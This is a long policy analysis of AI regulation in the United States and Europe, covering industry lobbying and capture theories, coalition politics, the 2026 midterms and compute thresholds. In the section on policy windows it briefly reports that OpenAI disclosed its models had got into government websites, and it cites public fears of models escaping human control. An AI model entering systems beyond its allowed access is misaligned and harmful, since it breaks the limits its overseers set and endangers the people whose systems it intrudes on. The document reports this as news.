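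Trade associations made companies' advocacy more effective. A congressional staffer said the associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, and two European experts thought the largest members had the most control over the associations. A company can therefore support regulation in public while its association opposes particular bills. Wei and colleagues note that many firms that favoured rules in public were much less supportive in private.

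According to the former staffer, companies could influence academia by funding academics who already agreed with them, without having to change anyone's mind.

Most of the interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. They mentioned exemptions written for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that move duties from model developers to the businesses that deploy the models. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* gives a reason to worry about such laws. In its model, weak requirements that fall only on the deploying business can leave a product less safe than no rule would.

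Only three interviewees talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, the main fear of the critics in the previous section. One said developers weren't yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they hadn't turned their models into successful businesses. That reason is weaker now that the leading companies have paying customers to defend. Another thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, since the cost already kept small firms out.

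Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about its influence. Citing the study as proof of capture therefore misuses it.

This sample can't show how common each channel is, because the experts weren't randomly selected and showing them a list of channels probably raised the counts for those channels. The counts also don't measure how much each channel changes policy. Only four interviewees considered donations important at the time, though a fifth expected them to become so, and AI investors and executives have since funded super PACs.

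Leaving out company staff protected the study from self-serving answers, but it also excluded the people who knew what the companies were trying to do. One outsider thought some firms sincerely wanted to protect the public, while another, the former staffer, suspected that large firms wanted to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them.

The interviews show that people in quite different jobs recognised the same channels and could give examples from their own work. Seventeen is a reasonable number for that purpose, because the field was small in 2024 and interview studies of this size have often reached the point where further interviews add little.

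Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for such channels in the news instead. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. The researchers found 25 of the articles through their own reading and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, so the choice of articles strongly affected the results.

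The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. The list of mechanisms includes exaggerating what AI can do and disregarding existing law, neither of which is regulatory capture unless it leads to a policy that harms the public. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show any effect on regulation. Their study is better evidence of which arguments companies and governments use than of how often capture happens.

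### The threat to leave

Birhane and colleagues' list includes threatening a government with economic loss and moving to places with weaker rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain how such moves affect regulation by modeling it as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that affects its citizens. Finally, a company may withdraw from the market. Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than obey its censorship laws, and Meta, Apple and others have held new AI models back from Europe, saying the law there was unclear.

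A threat to leave has most of its effect before any company leaves. A government that expects companies to go may decide not to regulate, and then no company has to act on its threat. This makes the threat easy to use, but its effect is hard to study because the laws it prevented were never written.

A developer's threat to leave a country is more believable when its market there is small. In an invented example, a developer earns $300 million a year in profit from one country, and a new rule would cost it $40 million. Leaving would lose it more than complying, so a government that knew both figures could ignore the threat. If the developer earned only $30 million there, the threat would be genuine. But governments rarely know what compliance would cost, because the company holds that information, so even a large country might give in to a bluff. Voters who would miss the product add to the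 pressure. Moving only the head office achieves little if the law covers everyone who deploys a model locally, as the Illinois audit law does.

Governments also compete with each other for AI investment, and companies can play them off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues described several possible outcomes. Countries might keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion, or agree on common ones. One large jurisdiction might set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when its charger rules led Apple to switch to USB-C worldwide. Or countries might insist on rules so different that companies have to build separate products. They expected something like the last outcome, with some cooperation among allies. They thought President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded some of the previous administration's AI safety measures, might encourage companies to move operations to the United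 States.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) describes a trade-off for companies between arbitrage, or exploiting gaps between countries' rules, and fragmentation, which raises the cost of serving all those countries. A single permissive standard would suit a global company better than differing rules. Lancieri and colleagues consider this the real danger, because it would look like international cooperation while mostly serving the companies.

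Fear of foreign rivals can also lead governments to weaken rules, even when no company threatens to leave. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments removing safeguards because they believe winning the AI race will make them secure. He accepts that AI raises real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger rules, since a race without safeguards endangers every country in it.

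American states haven't behaved as this theory would suggest. New York followed California's law closely instead of undercutting it, and Illinois then added the audits that California had left out. Few AI companies could afford to lose their customers in all three states. That may be one reason federal preemption matters so much to the industry. A company that can't credibly threaten to leave a state can still ask Congress to override that state's law.

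### Safety as an argument against regulation

Some critics think AI companies' safety work helps them avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, base their version of this argument on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how the makers of file-sharing software designed it to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it, and Yew and Judge find that AI companies use technology to do both.

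The examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online adverts with purchases in shops. Google said neither side could see the other's personally identifiable information. The method protected people's details, but it also supported an argument that privacy law didn't apply, and Google still learned more about what its users bought.

Yew and Judge's main example of changing the law is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Leading developers have promised to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability level. Anthropic's framework describes its tests as giving "strong evidence", and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed". But when governments considered regulation, both companies stressed how young the science was. OpenAI told American officials in 2023 that they should help to develop it, and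 Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 called its "nascency" a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that the two claims support each other. In their account, the tests are good enough to justify trusting voluntary promises but too immature for binding law, and more research, partly funded by the industry, is always the next step.

Other companies have sought looser rules for open-source software. Google asked the EU to leave it out of the AI Act, and the final law contains an exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought similar exceptions to SB 1047.

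Yew and Judge don't claim that any of these methods fail to protect people, and the argument from immaturity may well be correct. A law that required a particular test in 2024 could have been requiring a useless one by 2026. But an immature test also gives little reassurance, so a developer that opposes detailed rules on this ground ought to accept less detailed ones, such as a duty to publish the results. The paper doesn't show that the argument changed a lawmaker's mind. The closest it comes is a set of documents from the European Parliament's archive unit, which say that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, "ensures" that the model obeys them, something no training method can guarantee.

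Some critics also complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from ordinary harms. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies' focus on text and image generation allowed police and military uses to go unnoticed. In August 2024, the government's AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* takes these agreements as a sign that officials had agreed to regulate on the industry's terms.

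Research priorities only partly support this complaint. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the documentation of seven American and Chinese model families and the papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 studied harm to users' thinking or mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. But the most popular safety topics were misinformation and discrimination, which are ordinary harms, and malicious use came third. *Brainrot* suggests several possible reasons for this pattern, including that the industry has captured academic research and that companies concentrate on harms for which regulators can already punish them. If the second reason is right, regulation broadens safety work.

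People who work on catastrophic risk can cite SB 1047 as evidence that talk of catastrophe does not protect companies. The bill addressed that risk in a narrow class of the most advanced models, and the AI Now Institute itself reports that large parts of the technology industry fought it "with all their might". Defenders of narrow laws can add that discrimination and fraud are already illegal, whereas nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic afterwards. The federal FRONTIER Act would also let states keep their laws on ordinary harms such as discrimination and fraud.

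A critic could answer that companies may welcome discussion of catastrophic risk but oppose laws to address it, and that legislators who have passed one AI bill may feel they have dealt with the subject. This is possible, but to support it the critic would need an example of a legislature that dropped a rule on discrimination or surveillance because it had passed one on catastrophic risk.

Some safety researchers share part of the complaint. Yew and Judge compare voluntary safety measures to backburning, or lighting small fires to stop a large one, and they credit the term to the computer scientist Stephen Casper. Casper and his fellow AI safety researchers David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have argued that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can delay regulation, as tobacco companies once did.

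## The view that public pressure and broad coalitions decide which rules pass

Between 2024 and 2026, American states went from having no safety law for frontier models to having three, while the leading developers' reasons to avoid outside audits stayed much the same. Company interests alone therefore can't explain the change, although critics who fear entrenchment and critics who fear dilution both try to predict rules from what companies stand to gain. Other observers look at who allied with whom, what the allies believed and what was in the news.

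### Yandle's Sunday laws

The economist Bruce Yandle went to Washington in the 1970s to show federal agencies how to regulate more cheaply, thinking they adopted expensive rules by mistake. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he wrote that he had come to think the agencies were limiting their own political risk, and that a rule is easy to defend when two very different groups want it.

Yandle's own example of "bootleggers and Baptists" was the laws in some states that made legal liquor shops close on Sundays, though Andreessen applied the phrase to national Prohibition. Baptists supported the Sunday laws in public because they wanted less drinking. Bootleggers liked them because they had no legal competitors that day. The two groups never had to meet, and a legislator could please both while mentioning only the Baptists.

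The laws closed shops but did not stop anyone from drinking. A law that ended Sunday drinking would have ruined the bootleggers, so the allies agreed on the form of the rule but not on its purpose. The American Clean Air Act is a common later example. Congress's 1977 amendments led regulators to require scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, on new coal-fired power stations, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while eastern mines wanted to keep customers for their high-sulphur coal. The rule helped the mines by removing the main reason to switch to cleaner western coal.

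In AI, the safety groups are clearly the Baptists. The bootleggers are harder to identify. Andreessen gave that role to the chief executives of the leading companies, but OpenAI stopped asking for licences. Evaluators would profit from mandatory audits, but their industry is still small. Sometimes one organisation plays both roles. In 2023 the Teamsters union backed a California bill to require a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The union cited road safety, but the bill would also have protected its members' jobs. Governor Newsom vetoed it.

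The opponents of AI rules have the same kind of alliance. Academics who value open research make the principled case, and investors in start-ups provide much of the money. Since both sides fit the pattern, finding a bootlegger on one side doesn't help much in predicting which side will win.

Yandle thought social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it, so his theory predicts that the Baptists will start losing if the companies stop wanting a rule. But all three state laws passed after OpenAI had turned against licensing, so the Baptists evidently didn't need a company that wanted licences. A defender of Yandle could reply that the California and New York laws mostly require what the leading developers were already doing, so the Baptists didn't have to defeat anyone to pass them. That reply is weaker for the Illinois law, which also requires yearly outside audits.

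### Shared beliefs

The political scientist Paul Sabatier thought that beliefs hold alliances together better than interests do. His advocacy coalition framework, which he published in 1988 and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, describes a policy area as a long contest between a few coalitions. Each includes legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists who share beliefs and coordinate their work for years.

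Sabatier sorted coalition members' beliefs by how hard they are to give up. People almost never abandon general values, such as how far to trust markets. They are nearly as reluctant to change "policy core" beliefs about how serious a problem is and whether the state should force anyone to deal with it. They give up "secondary" beliefs, about deadlines or budgets, fairly readily. He expected new evidence to change the secondary parts of a policy, while a change in its core would usually need an outside shock, such as an election or a disaster.

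In Sabatier's terms, whether AI developers should have binding duties at all is a core question, and whether they get 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident is a secondary one. Supporters of SB 1047 lost the audits and the short deadline and still got a binding law in SB 53, as Sabatier would have expected. But Peltzman's politician, who trades industry profit against votes, would also have produced a weaker law, so the California case fits both theories.

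Looking at who changes position is more useful. Sabatier's framework predicts that groups organised around a cause will change position less than groups organised around money. OpenAI went from requesting licences to opposing them in two years, and it is hard to name a safety group that changed its position as much in so short a time. This supports the framework's account of the safety groups, and suggests that interests explain the companies' positions better than beliefs do. However, Sabatier wanted a decade or more of evidence, and the argument over frontier models began in earnest only in 2023.

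Sabatier and two colleagues also studied a land-use dispute at Lake Tahoe and found that people in a policy fight overestimate their opponents' power and malice. They called this the "devil shift". It is a reason to discount some accusations of capture that each side in AI policy makes against the other.

### Crises and short openings

John Kingdon tried to explain why a proposal can sit unused for years and then become law in months. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the American government, mostly about health and transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice some problems and ignore others, specialists keep refining their favourite remedies, and elections and the national mood shape the politics. A "policy window" opens when a crisis or a change of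 government lets somebody join the three together.

Policy windows close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, another crisis may arrive, or nobody may have a workable bill ready. Kingdon also found that a crisis seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and more often strengthens a worry people already had.

The events of summer and early autumn 2026 fit this account fairly well. Employees at AI laboratories had asked in July for the means to slow AI down, so OpenAI's disclosure in September that its models had got into government websites strengthened an existing worry. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, described the risk of models escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern.

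Proposals were also ready, because state laws already existed and the FRONTIER Act dated from July. But the quickest result was the voluntary accord of 29 September. Kingdon would have seen this as a danger for supporters of a statute, because an agreement signed at the White House lets officials feel that they have acted.

### Ball's argument about the other lobbies

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, doubts that AI companies are the main group to worry about. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that regulated firms shape their own rules, often without corruption, because officials who regularly meet a company's experts come to defer to them. But he writes that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats," or barriers that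 keep competitors out. He thinks large technology firms prefer to exploit existing law, and cites Amazon, which the legal scholar Lina Khan described as growing by steering around antitrust law.

One company is weak evidence for a claim about an industry, and there are counterexamples. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content. Facebook had such systems, and many small sites didn't. OpenAI's request for a ban on DeepSeek's models is another counterexample. Ball's claim is best read as a claim about what usually happens, which agrees with the Wei interviews, in which few experts brought up companies using AI policy against competitors.

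The second half of Ball's argument is stronger. He lists education, health care, finance, law, the media and other white-collar professions as groups whose income AI may threaten. These groups produce a large share of American output and include some of the country's most powerful lobbies. If Congress created one central AI regulator, they could all lobby it, and many would want it to slow AI down or make it less useful. Ball doesn't call this illegitimate, but he thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open and that a technical agency would hide them. For the technical work, he prefers several competing private bodies authorised by government.

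Legislatures may not resist these groups any better. The rule on licensed human review that he warns about comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate.

### How many groups now have a stake

Many of the groups that now lobby on AI began doing so because of a particular injury or threat. Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract stopped studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. Musicians in Tennessee won a law in 2024 against copying a singer's voice without permission. Parents sued Character.AI in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 after their teenage children killed themselves. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states and territories, warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children. Attorneys general can sue under existing consumer law without waiting for a new statute, which makes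 them unusually hard to block.

Few of these people were initially interested in stolen model parameters or engineered pathogens. They fought alongside the safety groups in 2025 because the proposed federal moratorium threatened all of their state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew from a compromise on the moratorium partly because she thought it left children and creative workers exposed.

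A bill that threatens many groups' state laws can unite them against it, but a narrower bill could split them. Because the FRONTIER Act would spare state protections for minors, child-safety groups would have less reason to fight its preemption of other state laws, and AI safety groups might have to fight it nearly alone. If the groups are united only by a shared interest, as in Yandle's theory, the others would leave once their own laws were safe. If they share a belief that AI companies need binding rules, as in Sabatier's theory, some should stay.

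### Positions before winners and losers

Tracing who gains and who loses does little to predict which rules pass if parties take sides before anyone knows who will gain. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, looked for this early side-taking in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to find passages about AI and work and to record what each speaker wanted the state to do, and they validated the model's labels.

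In the speeches, support for adoption and investment made up 55.2 per cent of the responses that politicians proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, and training 20.6 per cent. Compensation, which workers replaced by machines demand in the usual economic account, made up 2.3 per cent. So politicians were arguing about how far and how fast AI should spread while its effects on jobs were still unsettled.

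Parties also didn't simply represent the voters most at risk. Earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, yet radical-right parties joined conservatives and liberals in favouring AI adoption. The radical left was the clearest supporter of restriction. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year.

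This is decent evidence that party ideology and position matter, but an Olsonian could read the same numbers differently. Firms that expect to profit from AI already know who they are and want investment now, while workers who will lose their jobs in 2030 don't know it yet. The 55 per cent might therefore reflect early organisation by the expected winners. The speeches are also about work, not catastrophic risk, and even in 2026 fewer than one speech in a hundred dealt with AI and work.

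### What American voters said in autumn 2026

In 2026 the diffuse public, which Olson expected to stay inactive, became much harder to ignore. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

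AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. OpenAI began its pause in training during those five days, so the poll may have measured opinion when people were unusually alarmed. The question about human control also didn't ask respondents to give anything up for it. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half also rated innovation as highly important.

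*US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll of 3 November called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the subject of the same poll as "AI data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses that phrase for its own similar finding. The difference matters because a voter angry about a data centre that might raise her electricity bill need not have any view on model audits.

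The local votes were certainly about buildings. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 measures in ten states, and the side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them, with 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes. In all 13 cases where "yes" meant allowing a data centre, voters chose "no", so they weren't just ticking one answer out of habit. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 per cent voted to overturn four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before. The results somewhat overstate national opposition, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Still, concentrated interests with billions of dollars at stake lost to ordinary residents in almost every one of these votes.

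It is less clear that data centres decided the congressional elections. In an NBC poll in October, only 3 per cent of voters named them as the country's most important issue. Reason, which argues that they mattered, acknowledges that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished them. CBS News (2026) found that the economy and inflation drove the swing to the Democrats, and Lundry likewise calls it an affordability election in which data centres were the visible part. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

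Some of the stronger claims for this view need care. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records favouring AI. That means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats, because the party as a whole leans in favour of data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a climate group's exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue in battleground areas, but the group had an interest in that result.

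Politicians seem to have concluded that supporting AI regulation can win votes. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported. Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, praised his state's AI regulation in his victory speech. Pro-AI groups struggled to turn their election spending into wins, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

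### Attention fades, and somebody else drafts the law

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm about a problem tends to follow a cycle in which people discover the problem, demand action, learn what a solution would cost and then lose interest. Data centres became a national issue within a year, and public interest in them could fade as quickly. After the elections of November 2025, Fortune (2025) could find no exit polls on whether data centres had affected anyone's vote. Anger about electricity prices may last longer than fear of rogue agents, because people get electricity bills every month and serious incidents have so far happened less often.

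If so, the public may end up pressing for the wrong rule. Banning data centres in one town does nothing to make models safer, and the developer can build elsewhere. A company could also satisfy many opponents by paying for its own power supply. Safety groups would then lose allies who had never objected to the models themselves.

Even when public pressure lasts, a small number of people write the text of a law. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), compared battles over corporate takeover rules in several countries. He found that managers usually got what they wanted when voters paid no attention, but lost much of that advantage when voters did. A bill's passage may draw public attention, but its definitions, exemptions and agency guidance draw little. On this account, public pressure could decide that a law passes while companies decide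 much of what it requires.

The new Congress will test this view from January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and they seem eager to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But it is unclear what form legislation will take, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. President Trump opposes slowing AI development. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Those Republicans have little reason to fear that inaction will cost them votes, since 39 per cent of adults told AP-NORC that neither party can be trusted on AI.

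Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats gained full control of six more states in November and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

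## Do compute thresholds and licences cost small developers more?

People who think safety rules protect the leading companies say the same duty burdens a small developer much more than a large one. Simple arithmetic supports them when the law has no exemption for small developers. When it has one, whether small developers bear a heavier burden depends on where the threshold is set and what it measures.

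### The same cost for two companies

As an invented example, suppose every developer must keep a safety plan up to date, staff an incident desk and hire an outside auditor, and that this takes the equivalent of 20 people at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 5 per cent for one with $200 million. If both would otherwise have a 10 per cent profit margin, the large company loses 0.5 per cent of its profit and the small one loses half. Many AI start-ups make no profit, so they would have to pay with investors' money, leaving less for computing power.

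If the state exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and the large one pays what it did before. A company just over the line, with $510 million in revenue, pays the largest share of its revenue, about 2 per cent, which is 40 times the large company's share.

A company approaching the $500 million revenue threshold has a reason to stop growing. Crossing it adds $10 million in yearly costs, and at a 10 per cent profit margin the company needs another $100 million in sales to earn that back. It therefore makes more profit with revenue of $499 million than with anything from the threshold up to about $600 million. The width of this range is the yearly cost divided by the profit margin. A slow-growing company might stay below the threshold for years, whereas a start-up that doubles its revenue every year would get through the range in about three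 months and probably wouldn't bother to avoid it.

Companies respond to regulatory thresholds. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms stayed below that threshold. It estimated that the laws' cost was equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained the most.

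A compute threshold is easier to avoid than a revenue threshold, because staying under a revenue threshold can mean turning away paying customers. If the compute threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 could cut it to 9.9 × 10^25, about a sixth less, and its customers might not notice the difference.

An exemption can also leave the public unprotected. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and less than 10^25 in a little over three years. Companies with a fraction of the money could then build models with the abilities that worried lawmakers and stay below both the American and European thresholds, while the largest developers would still be paying to comply.

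### Published estimates of the cost

A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company selling a "high-risk" AI system, such as hiring software, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system if it had none, and about €71,400 a year running it. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent think tank receives money from technology companies, used the study's figures in a report that year to conclude that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 per cent of its profit. Researchers from the CEPS team replied that the highest costs applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work.

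In 2019, California's attorney general commissioned an estimate of the cost of complying with the state's privacy law. The consultants, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, put the initial cost at $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and an average of $2 million for a firm with more than 500. The estimated cost rose with firm size, but more slowly than headcount. It comes to at least $2,500 per employee in the smaller firm and $400 per employee in a firm of 5,000.

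The smallest firms do not always pay the most, though. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2022), Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang used the tasks workers did between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of wages that American businesses spent on complying with rules. The share averaged 1.34 per cent and was highest in workplaces of around 500 people. Exemptions probably explain part of this, since they spare small firms, while middle-sized firms have to comply without the economies of scale that large firms have.

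None of these figures is for a frontier developer. The EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. The evidence does not yet show that frontier safety laws have ruined small developers or that they are harmless to them.

### How many developers are above the lines

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, listed 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10^25 operations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and the others came from xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch marked the Claude estimate as speculative. Several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate.

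The list stops in mid-2025, so the totals are higher now. Epoch also found 22 models that it could not rule out. Where it inferred compute from a model's test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to move a model across a threshold.

For now, forecasts are the best guide to how many models the thresholds will cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

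These are counts of models, and one developer may have many. The number of companies is smaller and harder to establish. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, about systemic risk, to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The office did not publish their names, and a company that received a request may not have a model above 10^25.

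Small developers worry about the European threshold because the number of models above it is growing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

Epoch's list also shows that the 10^25 threshold is only a rough measure of a model's danger. The list includes Sora and two versions of Veo, which generate videos and are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. It leaves out DeepSeek, whose cheap model alarmed OpenAI enough that the company asked for a ban.

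### Why compute is a weakening guide

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that these included models that had set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology report, said that his colleague Sam McCandlish had described some of the models as well below 10^26 and said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's computing. If outsiders overestimated it for earlier models too, Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 and its forecast for 10^26 may both be too high.

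The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The Illinois law counts fine-tuning, so it matters that Anthropic's models were not below 10^26 just because the company left out those stages.

A 10^26 threshold could still cover Anthropic if the law applies to any company that has trained at least one model above it. In reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were above 10^26 and that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it. If he is right, Anthropic would have to publish a safety plan, but any duty that applies to each model above the threshold would not cover several models that many businesses use.

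A company would be exempt only if all its models were below the threshold. In mid-2025 the largest known models from Mistral, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia, Aramco and Inflection were trained with between 1.0 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so each company would have needed three to ten times as much computing to reach 10^26. Epoch's forecast assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in 18 months. A company that kept pace with the leaders has therefore probably crossed the threshold by now. One that fell behind on hardware but made up for it with better algorithms has not, and it could still have a very capable model. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate. Whether a company is covered now depends partly on how efficiently it trains its models.

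Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan anticipated much of this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Their example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem before answering, and it did better when it had more time to do so. That work happens after training, so the compute it uses doesn't count towards a training threshold. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

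Counting the operations is also hard. Developers use models to write training data for other models, and a law has to settle whether the computing for that data counts. Training runs fail and restart from a saved point, so some of the work happens twice. A model above the threshold might discover a better design, which the developer then uses to train a model below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever accounting kept their models below the threshold.

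Other measures of training have similar problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories each commit not to go below certain levels of pretraining loss until they could monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

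Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can't check this because the laboratories keep their figures secret. He acknowledged that publishing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, though claiming to get more out of each chip is also good advertising to customers and investors.

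Others see a threat to start-ups. In October the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that used the 10^25 line. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced his post, in which he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the forecast of 103 to 306 models by 2028 is right, he has a point about a line based on compute alone. It matters a great deal whether the bill also has a financial test.

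### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly regulate AI developers rather than individual models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in this one. They think five to ten American firms were at the frontier when they wrote. They compare this approach to banking, where the rules a firm faces often depend on its size, because products change quickly and a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators approve medicines individually, by contrast, because a pill does not become riskier when its manufacturer reorganises a department.

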